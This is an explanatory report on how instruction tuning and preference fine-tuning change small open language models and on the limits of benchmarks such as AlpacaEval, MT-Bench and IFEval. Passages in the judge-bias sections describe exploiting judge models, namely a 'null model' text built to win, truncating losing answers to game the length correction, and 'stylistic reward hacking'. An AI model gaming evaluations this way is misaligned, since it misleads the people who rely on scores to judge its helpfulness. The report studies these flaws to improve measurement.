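# Instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning in small open language models: effects on helpfulness and the limits of the tests

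## Base models, chat training and the meaning of helpfulness

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its first and longest round of training, pre-training, uses a huge collection of text and teaches it only that prediction. Developers then turn it into a chat assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example conversations, and usually preference fine-tuning, which trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or a program has marked one as better. Commercial chatbots and the small models that anyone can download are both made this way. For small models, with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, there is a fair amount of evidence on how much more helpful the extra training makes them, though the answer depends a good deal on what a given test counts as help.

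### What changes between a base model and an assistant

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) gives a well-known example: until recently, large models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because the word reaches the network as a few chunks rather than ten letters. Instructions about length cause a similar problem, since the user counts words but the model produces tokens.

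A base model has had only pre-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard example of how such a model responds to a question. Prompted with "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of ..." This is a good prediction, because a list of quiz questions is likely text, but it doesn't answer the question. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital of France is Paris and then stops.

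Lambert also prints a real pair of outputs, though from models far larger than those covered in this report. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, gives the name and his dates in office in two sentences. Both outputs contain the right name, so in this case at least, the fact was already in the base model and later training changed how the model used it.

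A chat-trained model stops at the end of its reply because of the chat template, a fixed format that wraps each message in special tokens. These tokens mark who is speaking (the user, the assistant, or a "system" message with background instructions) and where each turn ends. The software running the model ends the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces the end marker. Each family of models has its own markers. Lambert's exercise shows a small model learning to do this. It trains the 1-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples, and prints the model's replies to the same prompts every 50 steps. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces broken role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

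### The usual order of training

Developers save a copy of the model at various points in training. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the checkpoints that matter most here are the ones at the ends of the stages:

- Pre-training produces the base model.
- Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on example requests and answers, so that the model imitates the answers.
- Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same request and shifts the model towards the better one, in open recipes often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate model to score the answers.
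- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate answers to problems such as sums, and a program checks each answer and supplies the reward.

The practice of doing SFT before preference training goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. It then trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer human raters will prefer, on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and used its scores to train the assistant on 31,000 more. DPO, introduced in May 2023, removed the reward model. In *Tülu 3* (November 2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues added RLVR as a final stage. They also released the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, DPO and RLVR, so it is one of the few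 small models that outsiders can examine stage by stage.

Not every recent recipe follows this order. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MNN team, describes a 300-million-parameter model that has no preference stage of its own after SFT on 3 million question-and-answer pairs. Instead, it generates answers under the guidance of four teacher models specializing in knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code, each trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert describes this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, as popular among large models by 2026 but far from universal. Results about DPO on small models therefore cover one common method, which a new small model may well have skipped.

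### Which models count as small, and why people use them

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) collects published definitions, some of which set an upper limit of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while others require only that the model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) uses a hardware definition and adds that most models below 10 billion parameters would qualify as of 2025. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting a model inside a mobile word game, sets the limit at 3 billion. A limit of 8 billion includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that supply most of the published results on tuning, but the largest models under it are about eighty times the size of the smallest, so findings from the largest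 may not hold for the smallest.

One reason to use small models is efficiency. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Phones impose stricter limits. The MNN team wanted a model that used less than 300 MB of memory at its peak and ran at 200 tokens a second or more. Among the models they tested on an iPad Pro, which ranged from about 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the largest that met both targets had about 300 million. Their finished model takes up 173 MB.

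A model that runs on the user's device also works offline and sends nothing to an outside company. This helps with privacy but doesn't guarantee it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which measures a 360-million-parameter model at under 0.3 GB, points out that logging, telemetry and an insecure disk can still expose what a user types.

"Open" here means that a model's weights (its parameters) can be downloaded, though its training data often cannot. Barolo distinguishes open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 from the few projects, such as OLMo 2, that also release data, code and checkpoints. Outsiders can rerun any test on an open-weight model, but without the training data they cannot check whether the model was trained on the test questions.

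Small models also fail in ways of their own. *Less Is More* reports that a small model asked to reply in JSON, a strict format for structured data, may wrap the JSON in formatting marks, translate its field names into another language, or break off in the middle of a token. It may also produce valid JSON with the wrong values, so that the reply follows the formatting instruction but is useless.

### Helpfulness, instruction following and ability

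That last failure shows why the word "helpful" covers too much. Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user wanted. Instruction following is narrower and means doing what the request explicitly asks, including any constraint on form. Knowledge and reasoning ability determine whether the model can produce correct content at all. Suppose somebody asks for two paragraphs on why their bread did not rise, and the cause was dead yeast. A two-paragraph answer that blames another ingredient follows the instruction, but most bakers would prefer a four-paragraph answer that identifies the yeast, even though it is longer than they asked for.

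Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful model as one that follows instructions and also infers what the user wants when the prompt only implies it, for instance through a couple of worked examples. Their raters scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and recorded separately whether it satisfied any constraint in the instruction. The researchers ran standard academic tests as a separate measure. They acknowledged that the raters had not written the prompts and could only guess what the real users had meant, a weakness that applies to nearly all such ratings.

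Few developers of small models can afford panels of raters, so they rely on stand-ins. These are the common ones:

| Test | What it contains | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations; a judge model (a language model used as a marker) scores the answers from 1 to 10 | Helpfulness |
| AlpacaEval | 805 requests; a judge model chooses between the model's answer and a fixed baseline's, which gives a win rate | Helpfulness |
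| IFEval | Requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word count | Instruction following |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | Knowledge |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic problems in words | Mathematical reasoning |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Difficult tasks picked from a larger collection, BIG-Bench | General reasoning |

The ranking of two models can depend on the test. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 share a base model but differ in their later training. Lambert and colleagues report that Tülu 3 leads by about ten points on AlpacaEval 2 (34.5 against 24.2) and by less than two on IFEval (82.4 against 80.6), but trails by three on MMLU (68.2 against 71.2). Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an earlier case in which training on selected conversations raised a model's MT-Bench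 score but barely changed its MMLU score.

Knowledge tests are also a poor guide to helpfulness because they resemble only a small part of what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to their models and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering. In their best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Although raters preferred its answers, that InstructGPT model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of equal size on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, while the larger InstructGPT models improved.

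### The comparison that isolates one stage

Measuring the effect of a training stage requires testing the same model before and after it, on a test that the training data did not target. Comparing two finished models from different companies cannot isolate that effect, because they also differ in pre-training data, size and much else.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili after SFT and again after DPO. The test used more than 300 of the team's own prompts, with a maximum score of 3. Writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 and instruction following from 2.143 to 2.178, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the change in instruction following as a modest gain and knowledge as essentially unchanged, although knowledge fell by nearly three times as much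 as instruction following rose. With so few prompts and no margins of error, either change could be noise. Writing changed the most, but writing and instruction following were two of the three things the preference pairs were meant to improve, so the test partly measures what DPO trained the model to do.

Lambert and colleagues were more careful about this, dividing their tests into a development set, which guided their choices of data and method, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. The unseen set includes IFEval-OOD, a second collection of checkable instructions made for this purpose. It was needed because their RLVR data include problems built around GSM8K and constraints built around IFEval, so the final model's scores on those two tests partly reflect direct practice.

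A single test also cannot show whether a training stage was worthwhile. In the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 30.4 to 49.8 and the IFEval score from 82.4 to 85.0, but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. When making a model a better assistant weakens its other abilities, the loss is called an alignment tax. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3. The model is much too big to be evidence about small ones, but the pattern is a reason to check all three kinds of score for any stage.

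The base model's score can also mislead. Li and colleagues ran two versions of the last part of pre-training from one checkpoint, identical except that 7% of the data in one version consisted of instructions and answers. That version scored 51.21 on MMLU, against 43.75 for the other, and 28.89 on GSM8K, against 12.81. Both would ordinarily be called base models. Li and colleagues note that public reports rarely state whether a model has been trained on such data. If it has, comparing the base model with its SFT version understates the effect of instruction data, because the base score already includes some of that effect.

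Prompting can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A base model has no training in the chat template, so giving it bare requests overstates the tuned model's advantage. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred their largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint trained from it mostly avoids this problem, since both have learned to answer in the same format.

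## Scores given by a judge model, and what distorts them

Many papers on preference optimisation report only or mainly scores from a judge model, partly because a judge can score answers to requests that have no single right answer. A full run of AlpacaEval also takes under three minutes and costs less than $10, and in early trials GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But the score depends on which answer the judge compares with the model's, the order in which the two appear, and their length and tone. These effects can be as large as the gain developers report for a whole stage of training.

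### From request to score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In the usual version of the test, GPT-4 reads one model's conversation, scores each of the two turns out of 10 and explains its reasons. The final score is the average over all 160 turns, and it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single number.

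A wrong answer to a mathematics question can mislead a judge model even when the model is able to solve the question itself. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 comparisons on mathematics questions, and GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of them. When prompted to solve the problem before judging, it still failed in 6, often by repeating a mistake from the answers it was given. The best result, 3 failures, came from having GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers, then adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference.

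A little chat training raises the MT-Bench score a lot. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Meta's original LLaMA base model with 7 billion parameters scored 2.74. Vicuna-7B, the same model trained on just 3,000 conversations, scored 5.95. A version trained on about 77 times as many tokens of conversation scored only 6.00, although its MMLU score was 47.1, compared with 37.3 for the version trained on less data.

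AlpacaEval gives no marks out of 10. Its developers publish the procedure with the software, on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, and it runs as follows:

1. The model answers 805 fixed requests. They are short, with an average of about 165 characters according to EvalScope's *alpaca_eval* page, and each gets a single reply.
2. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer from the baseline model and puts the two in random order.
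3. A prompt shows the judge the request and both answers and asks it to rank them.
4. The software records the verdict. In version 1.0 this is a win or a loss, with half a win each if the answers are identical. Version 2.0 uses the probability that the judge assigns to each choice, so a 70% preference counts as 0.7 of a win.
5. The average over the 805 requests, as a percentage, is the win rate.

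Version 1.0 has GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo does both jobs.

Arena-Hard-Auto is a later test with 500 harder questions, which its developers chose from requests people typed into a public chatbot site. The judge first writes its own answer to the question, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice per question, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time. A statistical model turns the 1,000 judgments into a score with a margin of error, which can reach 4 points for models near the middle of the scale.

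### The baseline and the margin of error

A model's win rate depends on the baseline it is compared with, and changing the baseline can change the result greatly. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alpaca 7B, an early chat model from Stanford, has a raw win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 1.0 and 2.6% on version 2.0. The judge also changed between versions, but most of the drop probably comes from the much stronger baseline.

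The choice of baseline can change how much a training stage appears to help. OLMoE-1B-7B, a newer small model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. In tests by Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, DPO raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 from 69.2% to 84.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, the same two checkpoints scored 6.4% and 7.5%, but these figures also include a correction for length, so the baseline isn't the only difference between the tests.

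Scores from different reports are harder still to line up. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, give 9.70% on AlpacaEval 2 for a model that they call OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct. It is tempting to set this beside the 84.0%, but the two figures probably belong to different checkpoints. The Allen Institute released a second OLMoE in January 2025, with better training data, under almost the same name. Liu and colleagues do not specify which release they tested, but their other scores for it point to the later one:

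| Test | September 2024 release | January 2025 release | Model in the Instella-MoE report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 45.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 8.2 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 9.7 |

The first two columns come from Muennighoff and colleagues. If the model is the January release, its developers' own AlpacaEval 2 score is nearly double the one in the Instella-MoE report, possibly because the developers corrected for response length and Liu and colleagues may not have. The 84.0% and 7.5% scores are safe to use together when comparing baselines, since both belong to the September checkpoint.

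Changing the baseline can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because a judge's preferences need not be transitive. A judge may prefer text A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of Arena-Hard-Auto one at a time and found that the baseline and the wording of the judge's prompt made the most difference.

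Then there is sampling error, since 805 requests are only a sample of what people might ask. If $p$ is the win rate as a fraction and $n$ the number of requests, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

ChatGPT's win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 is 86.1%, so its standard error is $\sqrt{0.861 \times 0.139 / 804} \approx 0.012$, or 1.2 points, which matches the figure the developers publish on PyPI. Doubling it gives a 95% range from about 83.7% to 88.5%. The standard error is largest, at about 1.8 points, for a model that wins half the time. On the same leaderboard, Guanaco 65B leads Vicuna 13B by 71.8% to 70.4%, but each rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the lead is no real evidence that either model is better.

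Two models that answer the same requests tend to score poorly on the same ones, so comparing their scores on each request can detect a smaller gap than these separate errors suggest. However, the formula accounts only for variation from the choice of requests, not from using another judge, another prompt, or a second training run on the same data.

### The order of the answers and the judge's own style

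Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent for only 24% and chose the first answer for 75%. The test was deliberately hard, and people couldn't always tell the answers apart either, but the SFT and DPO versions of one small model may also produce very similar answers.

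Swapping the order of the answers is the most common remedy for position bias, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). The more careful method is to run every comparison twice and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which requires fewer judgements and makes the bias cancel out on average, leaving only noise. MT-Bench's single-answer marking avoids order effects because it doesn't compare answers, but its marks out of 10 are likely to drift more than choices between two answers when the judge model changes.

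Self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to establish. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges also favoured some other models. The researchers declined to conclude whether the bias was real because they had so little data. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a re-analysis of the same votes, tentatively suggests that it is real for GPT-4.

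Dubois and colleagues examined self-preference by having three judge models compare the same five models with GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged itself. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and Mistral Large still placed two other models above itself. Self-preference of this size matters most when the models being compared have similar scores.

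Newer judge models still show these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, length and self-preference biases in judges that handle both images and text, and length bias was worse than position bias. More capable judges do not seem to be fairer either. *Judging the Judges* cites a 2026 measurement in which self-preference had no strong link to a judge's ability.

### Length, and the correction for it

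Judge models tend to choose the longer answer. Human raters do too, which is partly why AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first. In its data, when one answer was clearly longer, people chose it 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge 68%. This preference became a problem when developers started competing on the leaderboard, because training a model to write longer answers is much easier than training it to write correct ones.

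Some judge models score an answer higher when it is padded with repetition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a list of five points became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9%.

Asking a model for more detail can greatly raise its win rate without any retraining. Dubois and colleagues added one line to the prompt, telling the model either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 24.4%.

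Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a request $x$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$P_x=\sigma(Q+L_x+D_x),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

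Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming one half. The model term, $Q=\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference in quality between the two models. The length term is $L_x=\phi\tanh(d_x/s)$, where $d_x$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that gap, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function flattens large gaps, because the thousandth extra word should count for less than the hundredth. The instruction term is $D_x=(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x$, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request for the baseline and the two $\psi$ coefficients let that difficulty affect each model differently. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all the models on the leaderboard and fit the other coefficients to each model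 separately, so a new entry doesn't alter old scores.

Setting the two lengths equal makes the length term zero. The average of what remains, over all the requests, is the corrected score:

$$W_{LC}=\frac{100}{805}\sum_{x=1}^{805}\sigma(Q+D_x).$$

A baseline measured against itself still gets exactly 50%, as it should.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across all the models in the experiment, the spread between the three prompting styles fell from about 25% of the average score to 10%. AlpacaEval's ranking also matched human votes slightly better. Open models tuned on preference pairs were among those that dropped furthest in the ranking. A DPO model built on Mistral, with answers nearly twice as long as the original GPT-4's, fell eight places, while one version of GPT-4 with short answers rose twenty.

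The benefit of length control is much less clear for small models. Alpaca 7B was the only small open model in the verbosity experiment. Switching from the concise to the verbose prompt raised its plain win rate from 2.0% to 2.9% and its length-controlled win rate from 4.5% to 6.8%. Both scores rose by about half, so length control did not reduce the relative gain for this model. These win rates are very low and come from only one model, but they are a reason not to assume that the correction works as well for small models as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

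The length correction also created a new way to cheat. A cheater can take GPT-4's answers, keep only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length. In Dubois and colleagues' test, answers altered this way had a win rate of 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. Adding a mild penalty on the length coefficient lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

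The formula corrects only for length. Any bias toward lists or toward phrasing like the judge's own stays in the score, although the same method could correct for a feature such as lists with an extra term. The formula also removes the advantage of length even where the longer answer was better because it explained more. Not every published score includes the correction. EvalScope's version of the test, for example, reports only the plain win rate.

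In 2024, researchers showed that a "null model", which returns the same uninformative text whatever the request, could achieve a high win rate on tests of this kind if given the right text. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, such an entry is at the top of AlpacaEval's leaderboard data. The text is designed to exploit the judge model, and an honestly trained small model is very unlikely to produce anything like it. Still, the result shows that a high win rate alone doesn't prove that the answers were helpful.

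### Style against correctness

Scores corrected for length may still be unreliable if judges have other biases. Feuer and colleagues tested whether judges also put style ahead of content. They used Arena-Hard-Auto but changed the judge's prompt to ask for separate verdicts on five qualities as well as an overall verdict. Most of the models tested were versions of Llama 3 8B with different chat training. Three of the four judges were from OpenAI and one was from Anthropic. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that models' scores for a quality rise and fall exactly in line with their overall scores.

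| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The startling figure for style doesn't prove that style determines the overall score. The same judge gives all six ratings in one reply, so if it rates an answer highly overall, it may raise the style rating to match. Correctness also tracks the overall score closely.

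Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence, because it changed the answers themselves. They took their best-scoring model's answers and altered all of them in one respect at a time. Making the wording bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for instance by turning "always" into "never", lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The edits aren't equal in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a single false fact is easy to miss, but a user who acts on the false fact is still worse off than one who has to put up with sarcasm.

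The subject of the questions hardly seems to matter either. The ranking of the models stayed much the same when Arena-Hard's carefully filtered questions were replaced with ones from general Reddit forums such as AskHistorians.

Judge scores also correlate only weakly with other kinds of test. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and at 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Human votes correlated only moderately better with LiveBench and HELM, at 0.65 and 0.68, so part of the disagreement may reflect what people like rather than a fault of judge models. Eight models are very few for estimating a correlation.

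For a direct comparison on small models, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has 152,380 items, all with known answers. They ran it on Llama 3 8B after SFT on three different datasets, and again after DPO on a preference set called UltraFeedback:

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score (Arena-Hard-Auto) |
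|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat, SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, SFT and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie, SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The margins of error are about half a point or less for knowledge and safety, and about 3.5 points for instruction following. The judge ranks the three SFT models in the exact reverse of their order on instruction following and on safety. DPO more than doubled the judge's score for Magpie and nearly tripled it for Tulu, but knowledge scores fell every time, and no change in instruction following exceeded the margin of error. The only large improvement outside the judge's score was Magpie's 5-point gain in safety. Feuer and colleagues describe the Magpie model's long, didactic, blandly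 polite answers as "stylistic reward hacking".

They found that SFT affected scores on tests with known answers more than preference fine-tuning did. Scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench rose with the number of SFT examples, and instruction following rose the most. The judge's score did not follow that pattern. Variety in the requests also helped. Training on Replete Coder, a set of 2.8 million programming examples, produced a score of 5.3 on coding tests, while Meta's general-purpose chat training, with roughly 3 million examples, produced 18.3. Meta's data and methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

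The case against preference optimisation is weaker than it looks from the table. All the DPO runs used the same set of about 60,000 preference pairs. Some other methods, notably ORPO, did better than DPO in the same experiment, though none beat plain SFT on every measure. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters, and earlier work at Anthropic found that preference training damaged other abilities only in small models, so the losses may be partly due to the models' size.

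### When one family of models writes, labels and judges

Small models often learn from larger ones, so a judge model's preferences can also affect the result through the training data. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, which OLMoE's developers also used for DPO. If GPT-4 tends to rate long answers with headings and bullet points higher, DPO on its labels trains the small model to write more of them, and a GPT-4 judge then gives the small model a higher score, whether or not users are any better off.

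SFT can start the same loop without any preference labels. Vicuna learned from conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. Zheng and colleagues say that a small set of these can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4", and that people's preferences are roughly similar to GPT-4's. This makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the loop, since a style that pleases the judge may well please readers too. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models trained on their own outputs.

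A recent example is *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts how strongly DPO enforces each preference pair according to how serious the difference between its two answers is. Three commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, assessed that difference for 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers told them to give no credit for length, which should weaken one part of the loop. But they tested the four resulting models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the usual judge and the baseline. The new method beat ordinary DPO on the length-controlled win rate for two of the four models.

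Using a judge from a different company would deal with self-preference, but not with preferences that large models share. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, the Anthropic judge's overall scores followed its style ratings just as closely as the three OpenAI judges' scores followed theirs. At least one of the tests has to be scored by something other than a language model to avoid these shared preferences.

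## Instruction following checked by a program

IFEval is the most popular test of this kind. It uses only instructions that a short program can check, such as "write at least 25 sentences", so a judge model's preferences can't affect the score. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason to test their 4-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. But counting sentences doesn't show whether any of them is true, and developers can train a model on the same checks that the test uses.

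### How IFEval marks an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the test at Google from 25 types of constraint. These are some of them:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Include certain words, avoid others, or use one a set number of times |
| Length | At least, at most or around a given number of words or sentences |
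| Format | An exact number of bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, or JSON only |
| Case and punctuation | All capitals, all lower case, or no commas |
| Start and end | Finish with an exact phrase and add nothing after it |
| Combination | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |

The researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each simple request. They used a language model to find combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the rest. Then they checked and edited the prompts by hand, which left 541.

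Each type of constraint has its own checking function, which returns true or false. Strict scoring runs the function on the model's unedited reply, so it sometimes fails an answer that most people would accept. Suppose the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type are part of the text, so the ending doesn't match.

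Loose scoring allows for this by testing eight versions of the reply. One is the original, and the others come from applying three edits singly and in every combination: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. If $c(r)$ is 1 when reply $r$ satisfies a constraint and 0 when it doesn't, and $T_1,\dots,T_8$ are the eight versions, then

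$$c_{\text{loose}}(r)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} c\big(T_t(r)\big).$$

Loose scoring makes the opposite mistake now and then. A reply that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is gone.

There are also two ways to add up the results. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model satisfies, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it satisfies every one. Take a test with three prompts:

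| Prompt | Constraints | Satisfied | Whole prompt passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | No |
| C | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The model satisfies 5 of 6 constraints, so its instruction-level accuracy is 83%. It passes 2 of 3 prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 67%. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower because one missed constraint fails the whole prompt. A model that satisfied each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 51% of prompts with three constraints.

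### Why scores from different reports don't line up

Two ways of checking and two ways of counting give four scores for the same set of answers. Zhou and colleagues published all four for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |

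The highest and lowest scores are 16 points apart for PaLM 2 S and less than 9 for GPT-4, so the choice of score probably matters more for weak models, including most small ones.

Developers haven't settled on one of the four scores. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses prompt-level strict accuracy and cites DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as precedents. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) averages all four scores, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls that average the standard protocol. Muennighoff and colleagues report loose accuracy for OLMoE. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), "Acc_ins" means prompt-level accuracy, though a reader could easily take it for instruction-level accuracy.

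It is easy to go wrong by mixing reports. *SmolLM2* (2025) gives an average IFEval score of 56.7 for its 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had some training on IFEval-style constraints, and 47.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a lead of about 9 points. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same Qwen model 42.5. Anyone who took each developer's own figure would find a lead of 14 points. (On MT-Bench, the Qwen model is ahead, 6.52 to 6.13.)

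Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 71.2 in Qwen's own report but 56.7 in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which counts an answer as a success only if it meets every constraint. This gap of nearly 15 points is about as large as the whole range across scoring variants for PaLM 2 S. The scoring variant should matter less for a stronger model, so differences in prompts or software probably contribute too.

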